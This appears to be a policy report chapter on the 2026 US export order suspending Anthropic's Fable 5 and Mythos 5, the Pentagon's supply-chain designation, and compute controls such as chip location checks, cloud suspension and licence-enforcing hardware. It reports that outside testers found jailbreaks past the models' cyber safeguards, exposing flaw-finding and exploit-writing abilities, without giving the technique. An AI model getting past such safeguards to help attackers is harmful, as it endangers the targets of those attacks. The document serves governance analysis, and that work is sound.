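The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control the export of items that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. An item can be a physical good such as a chip, software, or *technology*, which Congress defined as information necessary for the development, production or use of something else, such as the recipe for etching a chip. BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and a company needs a licence to send one to certain countries.

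An export can take place without anything leaving the country. If an American company shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to India, called a *deemed export*, and the company may need a licence. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an *is-informed letter*, which can cover an item that no published rule controls. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular Chinese customers, according to former State Department legal adviser Brian Egan in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The government does not publish these letters, but a public rule often follows.

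Before 2026, Commerce had tried to control AI models only by restricting exports of their weights. A rule issued in the last week of the Biden administration required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights and the weights of closed models less powerful than the best published ones, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. BIS did not think any existing model met these criteria. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule and moved to formally rescind it in November 2026.

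### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against helping hackers. Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI. The American government and other testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

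Amazon researchers then found a way past some of the safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials. Tense calls between officials and Dario Amodei followed. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by Business Standard.

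Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone before midnight. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that critics thought the letter amounted to licensing, which Trump's order on voluntary testing had disclaimed ten days earlier.

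Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

The withdrawal came with conditions, which Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* from a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments. Anthropic still described its goal as a shared, voluntary standard for the industry. But its promises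 are no longer strictly part of an informal regime, because an agency has threatened to enforce them.

### The disputed grounds

Commerce never published its reasons, so most of what is known comes from people with a stake in the dispute. David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a *jailbreak*, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. He said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

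Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor software flaws. It spent two weeks checking, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, restricting Fable denied attackers almost nothing. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison.

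Some evidence supports the government's side. On 9 June a team leader at Britain's AI Security Institute announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That would be much more serious than a narrow jailbreak, although Commerce was reacting to Amazon's finding, according to the same report.

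Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* instead attributed the controls to officials' fear that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that this rests on a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised it with the company. Such a fear would explain why Lutnick relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence, but it doesn't explain as well why the controls ended soon after Anthropic had improved Fable's filters.

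Anthropic objected mainly to the standard. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, no frontier developer could release anything. It had warned when it released Fable that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

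### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in an article on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order is legally valid as written only if a model counts as a controlled item, using it counts as an export, and the two provisions support a worldwide licence requirement.

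The government could probably defend treating at least a model's weights as technology, because they are information needed to run the model and the 2025 rule had already classified them that way. But Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, which Commerce had never controlled before, and did not identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and almost certainly did not refer to chatbots.

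Remote use is the weakest part of the government's case. Fable's weights stay on the servers that run it, and a customer in Toronto receives only answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that using software over the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it regulate remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power. Congress has not passed the bill. In November BIS nevertheless claimed similar authority over remote use of advanced chips, so it seems to have changed its view of what existing law allows.

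Commerce might have argued that Fable's answers are technology, since working attack code is sensitive information and each answer reaches the user. A Harvard Law Review blog essay concludes that this argument does not fit the letter, which named the models and not their outputs. Most of those outputs did not exist yet, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. The order's legal basis was probably stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees, because some of them presumably worked with the weights directly, which resembles an ordinary deemed export.

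The worldwide scope is also hard to justify under the military-intelligence rule, which concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The government's best answer is that a Chinese officer could sign up through a front company in Paris, so a ban limited to China would be easy to evade. That argument is reasonable for anonymous customers but weak for British government testers. The provision on emerging technologies is not confined to a few countries, but it helps the government only if the model is a technology and its use is an export.

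*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the legal authority as plausible and the facts as murky. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its Canadian developers could no longer use Fable. It argued that the order exceeded the 2018 act and the law on emergency economic powers, and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It dropped the suit once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Even though Legion had sued within eleven days, the order ended a week later without a court ruling, so Commerce could still send another developer the same letter.

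### The order as a fallback

The June order was impressively fast. Lutnick acted three days after the models' release, and Anthropic switched them off less than seven hours after receiving the letter. A developer that feared a reckless American rival could reasonably have become more confident that somebody would stop the rival in time.

But Anthropic was not a reckless rival. It had a testing agreement and had let the government attack its safeguards before the launch. Sacks says Anthropic refused a request to withdraw Fable, but no other developer was holding back a comparable model because of narrow jailbreaks, so Anthropic was not refusing to do what the others were doing.

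A penalty deters refusal much less if it also falls on cooperative developers. Suppose a letter like Lutnick's does 100 units of harm to a developer. If refusers have a 30% chance of receiving one and cooperating developers have a 5% chance, refusing adds 25 units to a developer's expected harm. If cooperating developers have a 25% chance, refusing adds only 5. Cooperation may even increase the risk of receiving a letter, because the more outsiders test a model, the more likely they are to find something that alarms an official.

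Developers also could not tell from the order what they should avoid. Hoefer distinguishes two standards that Commerce might have been applying. Under an *incremental-risk* standard, officials restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do substantially more than other available models do. Under a *capability-based* standard, they can restrict a model for having a sensitive ability, even if a dozen other models have it. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, Fable's jailbreak would not have justified controls under the incremental-risk standard. It could have justified them under the capability-based standard, but nearly every frontier model has some ability that could do the same.

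Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the capability-based standard because it is easier to administer. Officials can judge a model's capability by testing that model alone, but to judge incremental risk they also need current knowledge of what every other model can do. CAISI already runs capability tests, but the government has published nothing that links a result to a restriction. Of the trigger elements described earlier, Lutnick's letter named the decider and the action, but not the event or the threshold. It explained how to apply for a licence, but a rival that wanted to avoid restrictions had no rule to follow.

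At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, American AI companies would be harmed too, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Foreign customers who worry about this can download a Chinese model that no American official can switch off. If many do, a fallback that relies on control over American models will cover less of the AI in use.

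### A developer with nothing to export

Suppose a company trains a frontier model in a Texas data centre, employs only citizens and permanent residents, and uses the model solely for its own AI research. No foreign person has access to the model, so the company needs no export licence. Lutnick's letter covered any "transfer (in-country)", but in export law that phrase means a change of user or purpose within a foreign country, so it does not reach domestic use. An is-informed letter would therefore not stop this company, although it is the sort of developer that rivals observing a training pause would fear.

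Few real developers are so purely domestic. Anthropic's foreign employees were important enough that Lutnick exempted them in the second letter. A similar order could force a company to lock some of its researchers out of its best model, which might slow it down considerably. The company could still continue with everyone else and apply for licences for the researchers it most needed.

A developer could also avoid export controls by publishing its model's weights. Export rules generally do not cover published information, and the 2025 rule expressly exempted published weights. If an American developer released its weights before receiving a letter from Commerce, the department would have very little left to control.

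R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials enforce them by tracking goods. The shutdown in June worked without one because Anthropic controlled access to its model. It had kept the weights private, could cut off every user at once, and chose to obey. Export controls are therefore most effective against developers that already control access to their models, and least effective against those that publish weights or work in secret.

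### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over the permitted uses of Claude, the company's main model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the contract terms for military users had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

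This restraint was much like voluntary deferral, since Anthropic could lawfully have sold Claude for both uses. On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Biden's reporting duty had relied on the same act, but Hegseth was proposing to use it to remove a developer's limits.

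Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It rested on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court, according to the company's brief to the appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026).

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation made under one of them, section 3252 of the defence code, on 26 March and ruled against it on 27 August. Congress wrote that section to deal with adversaries that might sabotage military systems. The government justified the designation solely with a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed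 it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo had emailed Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company due process and violated the statute.

Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She rejected the penalties that went beyond this choice, above all the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, that ban would have covered the cloud companies that serve both Anthropic and the military. It could have deprived Anthropic of the computing power it needs even for internal research, which no export order could do.

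The appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the designation under the other statute, section 4713 of the federal procurement code, by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the company's free-speech and due-process claims. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). Both rulings stand for now, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work but cannot enforce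 the wider boycott.

The majority's view is defensible. A military that relies on a supplier needs to know that the product will work when ordered to, and it has no obligation to buy one with conditions it dislikes. Other developers, however, can learn from this that if they openly keep a limit, they can lose a large customer and be publicly labeled a security risk. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, so a rival was ready to take the business.

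This risk makes every kind of deferral harder to sustain. In the earlier example of a nervous member, an expected government penalty of 2 for restraint would cut the value of deferring from 3 to 1 and raise the required chance of stopping a refuser from 0.7 to 0.9. So if one government department punishes restraint, another has to provide a much stronger fallback to sustain deferral.

### The case for speed and secrecy

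Supporters of the June order argue that officials facing a security threat cannot wait for a hearing. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out a reading on which a sweeping suspension is the conservative choice, because the government stops the transfer first and settles the technical dispute later. Hoefer adds that nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread. If officials wait for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous, the proof may come too late. Secrecy also has a practical justification, since publishing the details of a working jailbreak would help the people the order was meant to stop.

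These are good reasons to act before explaining anything to the public, but they do not justify keeping the explanation from the developer, which has to fix the problem and already knows more about its model than the officials do. Anthropic had to infer the government's concern from conversations and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It eventually trained a filter that, by its account, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless coding requests. Anthropic might have fixed the problem sooner if the government had described it in writing on 12 June.

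The argument for secrecy also weakened once the filter was in place, because Commerce could then have explained its decision without exposing users to much risk. Egan thought Commerce should say publicly what threat it had seen, what steps would resolve it and whether other models might face the same treatment. He conceded that without broader AI safety regulation, Commerce might have no option except private letters to individual companies. If the reported Chinese access to Mythos was the real reason for the decision, officials may have needed to stay silent to protect an intelligence source, but a judge could still have read the evidence in private.

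## Control of chips and cloud computing

Anthropic obeyed the June export order. Another developer might refuse such an order, but it would still need compute, which developers usually get from other companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out chips in their own data centres. Officials can therefore act through these suppliers even if the developer does not comply.

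### Why compute is easier to control than other inputs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies four properties that make it possible to control compute. Compute is *detectable*, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. It is *excludable*, because chips are physical objects that suppliers can withhold. It is *quantifiable*, because officials can count chips and the operations they perform. Its supply chain is *concentrated*, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. When the paper was published, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips.

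Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but Sastry and colleagues rated none of these high on any of the four properties. A developer can copy an algorithm in seconds, and no inspector can measure what a researcher knows. A finished model is also hard to control, because anyone who obtains its weights can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Compute controls are therefore much stronger during training than afterwards, so they suit long training pauses, the kind of deferral that most needs a fallback.

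### How many chips a refuser needs

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several of the laws described earlier, and to finish in 100 days. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so assume the developer gets 40% of that speed. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ useful operations, so the run needs roughly 29,000 chips. At 700 watts each, the chips draw about 20 megawatts, not counting cooling, and that much power use is hard to hide from an electricity company.

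Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can reach the same capability two years later with a ninth of the computation, or about 3,200 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes this threefold rate from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. The rate may be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about six times a year, and its second method gives about nine, with a range from three to 40.

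Newer chips reduce the number further. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100 and H200, is about 2.25 times as fast as the H100 at the same precision.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | H100 chips needed after two years | B200 chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | 13,000 |
| 3 times | 3,200 | 1,400 |
| 6 times | 800 | 360 |
| 9 times | 360 | 160 |

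At the sixfold rate, 800 H100 chips would draw just over half a megawatt, and a developer could put them in an ordinary industrial building.

A steady yearly rate is a simplification, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In its experiments, small models also gained much less than large ones. Efficiency might therefore stall for years and then jump, and a refuser with few chips might benefit less from the jump than a leader with many.

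The falling numbers matter less if frontier training runs keep growing. The compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). If this continued for two years, a frontier run would need 16 times as much compute, or about 460,000 H100 chips. A refuser with 800 chips could then match only a two-year-old model. That would not frighten the leaders, although the model might still be dangerous if misused.

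A pause changes this, because the members' models stop improving while the refuser's algorithms keep improving. Six months into a pause, matching a 10²⁶ model would take about 17,000 H100 chips at the threefold rate and about 12,000 at the sixfold rate. Officials would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters as the pause went on.

### Five points of control

A government could intervene when someone sells, moves or rents a chip, while the chip is running, or through rules built into it. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

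| Control | What must exist beforehand | Who acts | How fast | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | A list of controlled chips and buyers | BIS and chipmakers | At once for new chips; never for installed ones | In force for exports only |
| Location checks | Software on the chips and trusted servers | Chipmakers and data centres, then BIS | Minutes to detect a move; weeks to investigate | Bill close to passing |
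| Customer identification and reports of large runs | Customer records and a shared count of chip use | Cloud companies | Days to weeks | In force for some overseas data centres |
| Suspension of cloud service | A contract term or legal order | Cloud companies | Minutes to hours | Possible under contracts; no dedicated power |
| Rules built into hardware | New chips in wide use | The chip itself, or whoever renews its licence | At once when installed; years to install | No requirement |

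The United States has used only one of these controls, limits on chip sales, on a large scale. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. But a sales ban does not remove chips the buyer already has. A developer that already had 100,000 H100 chips could still complete the 10²⁶ run in 29 days.

Export law also does not cover a sale from Nvidia to an American developer in Texas. Nvidia could decline to sell, but the White House accord it signed does not commit it to police its customers. If Nvidia agreed with other chipmakers to refuse a customer, they would face the antitrust risk described earlier.

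### Location checks

A location check uses the speed of light to calculate the maximum distance between a chip and a server. The server, whose location is known, sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. If a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur answers a server there within 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most five milliseconds to travel each way. Light travels about 1,500 kilometres in that time, so the chip can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because the network may be congested.

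IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that software-based location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) expects such checks to be feasible within about a year and suggests using them to decide where to send inspectors. BIS had a small budget and outdated technology in July 2026, so it could not inspect every data centre itself.

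The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track advanced chips sent abroad. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's conduct supports his account. On 30 November the company announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports chips' locations and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

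Congressional leaders have agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Opponents think the act would make chips less secure. In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares it to the Clipper chip, a failed US scheme from the 1990s to give the government access to encrypted calls, and doubts that location checks would work at scale. The comparison fits a remote off-switch better than a location check in which the chip sends a signed reply to a server. Under its text, the bill does not require a kill switch or geofencing, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

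Without an off-switch, a location check can only start an investigation. It also doesn't reveal what a chip is computing, and the act would not cover chips that never leave the United States. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require every advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede* (2026).

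### Cloud customers and large training runs

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Ansari reports that software can use such records, along with power and network data, to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy. But those results came from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise a training run.

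In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using emergency economic powers to require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers (Justia, 2024). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule would also have let the department impose "special measures" to keep malicious foreign hackers off American cloud services. Consultation closed in April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no final rule since. Even if finalized, the rule would have been a weak fallback against an American company that refused to coordinate, because it applied to foreign customers.

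The department has gone further with data centres abroad. The interim rule of 19 November 2026 from its Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), targets companies based in China, or with a parent there, that rent chips they cannot lawfully buy. It also covers companies from other countries under American arms embargoes. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre will give such companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

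With 750 H100 chips, the training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years, so the threshold is strict today. But if algorithms improve sixfold each year, those chips could produce an equally capable model in about 107 days by late 2028. The department would have to lower the threshold repeatedly to keep it as strict.

The rule requires suppliers and data centres to identify their customers. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that they may also need to know their customers' customers. A refuser that stays silent can therefore lose access without anyone proving what it planned to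 do.

The rule took effect at once, but data centres that already served such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. It is uncertain whether the rule would survive a court challenge, given the doubts described earlier about BIS's authority over remote access. Nvidia has said it supports a law giving the department explicit authority.

No comparable federal rule has covered a domestic developer's large training runs since Trump revoked Biden's reporting order. A new law could require cloud companies to report each large customer's total use to one agency. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million H100 chip-hours, so the agency could ask for a report when a customer reaches 7 million chip-hours, well before the run finished.

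### Suspending cloud service

A cloud company can suspend a customer's account within minutes, and Ansari says this practice is widely used. If a developer refuses to coordinate and rents its chips from a cloud company, suspending its account is probably the fastest way to stop its training without its cooperation.

A cloud company would need a legal basis to suspend service to a developer that refused a voluntary pause. Its contract might allow suspension for breaking the law, but refusing a voluntary pause doesn't break any law. The developer could therefore sue for breach of contract unless a law or government order protected the cloud company. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would not provide that protection, since the bill isn't law and only a danger would trigger the order. Congress could authorize a narrower order requiring cloud companies to stop a named training run for, say,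 14 days while leaving the developer's existing products online.

Suspending a developer's cloud access would not erase its partly trained model. A developer with a recent copy could continue training at another cloud company, so officials would have to notify every large provider at the same time. Officials should also make the decision to suspend themselves, because some cloud companies have a financial interest in the outcome. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic and competes with it, so a decision by Google to suspend Anthropic would look suspicious even if justified.

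### Rules built into hardware

A chip could enforce a limit itself. In one design that Ansari describes, the chip needs a cryptographic licence from an authority and drops to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expires. An expiring licence works better than a stop signal because the chip's owner could block the signal but can't forge a renewal.

Controls that stop AI chips from working without a licence do not exist at the scale a fallback would need. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely. If work began in January 2027, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Chips sold before then would still work without a licence.

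The authority that issued licences would also have great power over every company that used the chips, and other governments might refuse to buy them. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce this risk but would also make shutdowns slower.

#### Commitments that a developer cannot revoke

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that developers could use to bind themselves. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, open-source processor, which would check the data and instructions passing in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the chip's secret keys and could disable the chip permanently.

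The owner could set this processor to follow a rule for a fixed period, and could not cancel the rule early. Suppose four developers agree not to train any model above 10²⁶ operations for six months, and each sets its chips to block such a run. The processors record how much computation went into every intermediate result, so they can add up the total for a run spread over thousands of chips. They also give the other developers cryptographic proof that the rule is in place, without revealing anything about the models.

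In a prisoner's dilemma, a binding commitment prevents both developers from going ahead, so neither needs a penalty to keep its promise. In an assurance game, proof that a rival has bound itself would give a developer the confidence it needs to hold back too.

One developer still has to commit first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that developers take turns, each binding a small share of its chips. If the share is a tenth, the first developer risks only that tenth before it sees whether the others follow. They also suggest renewing commitments before they expire. If six-month commitments were due for renewal two months early, the others would have two months' warning when a developer didn't renew.

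Much of this has not been built. When Petrie and colleagues wrote, Nvidia's secure-computing features did not yet work across several chips at once, and a frontier training run needs thousands. Engineers would also have to build enclosures that could resist tampering by a government laboratory, and work out how to count operations when a developer might disguise earlier computation as training data. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the second processor would slow the chip down. A simpler early version could use existing network hardware, seals and cameras. It would be easier to defeat but might be good enough for agreements between companies under the same government.

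The device would help developers that want to cooperate but fear being the only ones to do so. It would not constrain a developer that kept its old chips and refused to commit. To use the device as a fallback, a government would have to require it in new chips or give officials control over its licences, and the commitments would then no longer be purely voluntary.

### What chip controls on China have done

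The controls on China are the best available test of whether denying chips to an unwilling developer slows it down. Officials and reporters have found many ways that companies get around the controls. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia's advanced B300 chips also recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom used, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

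Nvidia called the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae. The company has a commercial interest in that view, and known cases are presumably only part of the total.

Many Chinese companies used American AI chips without smuggling them, by renting computing power from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which became leading importers of the chips after 2022. Renting this way was apparently lawful for them. BIS now maintains that supplying chips for this purpose had been illegal since 2023 (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026), but it did little to enforce any such rule.

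American policy also changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, then said in July that it would grant them. It later allowed sales of the stronger H200 case by case, although Nvidia has since stopped those sales. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required approval for AI chip exports worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026). In November it added licence requirements for five more countries. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure that lawmakers have agreed to put in the defence bill, would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months.

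These reversals make the controls harder to judge, because no strict version stayed in force for long. They also suggest that a nervous AI developer should not rely on a sales ban that a president can relax a few months later.

#### Slower rivals or faster substitution?

Supporters of the controls can argue that Chinese companies would have little reason to use front companies and overseas data centres if the chips they could get at home were good enough. China also made few AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. Huawei's alleged purchases from TSMC were several times that number, so some of its apparent success in replacing Nvidia may have come from evading the controls. In July 2026 Kimi K3, one of the best Chinese models, still lagged behind the best American models.

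Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Chinese data centres that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips have to buy from someone else, and their money helps Huawei and others improve. Nvidia reported in August that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, though by Eastland's account it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Kimi K3 was also good enough to cause panic in Washington, despite four years of controls.

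Both readings are probably right, but about different periods. The shortage slowed Chinese developers soon after the controls began, while a domestic chip industry takes years to build. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, so it would have replaced some foreign chips with its own anyway. Kimi K3's performance alone cannot show how much the controls mattered, because nobody knows how close it would have come to the American frontier without them.

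A fallback may only need to delay the refuser. A delay reduces what a nervous member stands to lose, so that member needs less assurance that someone will stop the refuser. But chip controls work less well each time a government uses them, because the target finds other suppliers. Even a threat to use them gives a potential refuser a reason to stockpile chips.

### Refusers that compute controls may miss

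Several of the strongest potential refusers, including Google, Meta and xAI, own data centres and so do not depend on a cloud company. Suppose 60% of likely refusers rent their chips, and officials could stop 95% of them in time. The other 40% own their data centres, and officials could stop only 20% of those. The overall chance of stopping a refuser is then 0.65, slightly too low for a member that requires 0.7. If inspections let officials stop 40% of the owners, the overall chance would rise to 0.73 and the member would stay. A power to inspect private data centres may therefore help the agreement more than any improvement in cloud controls.

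Training across several sites is a smaller problem at present. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread over several continents, using ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, and splitting a run among many small sites would probably slow it down. But a large developer could divide a run among a few data centres with fast links between them. If ten cloud companies each hosted a tenth of the 10²⁶ run, each would see a customer using only 2,900 chips, so a single agency would have to add up their reports to detect the run.

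The November rule partly addresses this by adding together "linked data centers", which share workloads as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company could still rent just under 750 H100 chips at each of 40 unlinked data centres, but if it trained one model across all of them, officials could argue that it had linked them.

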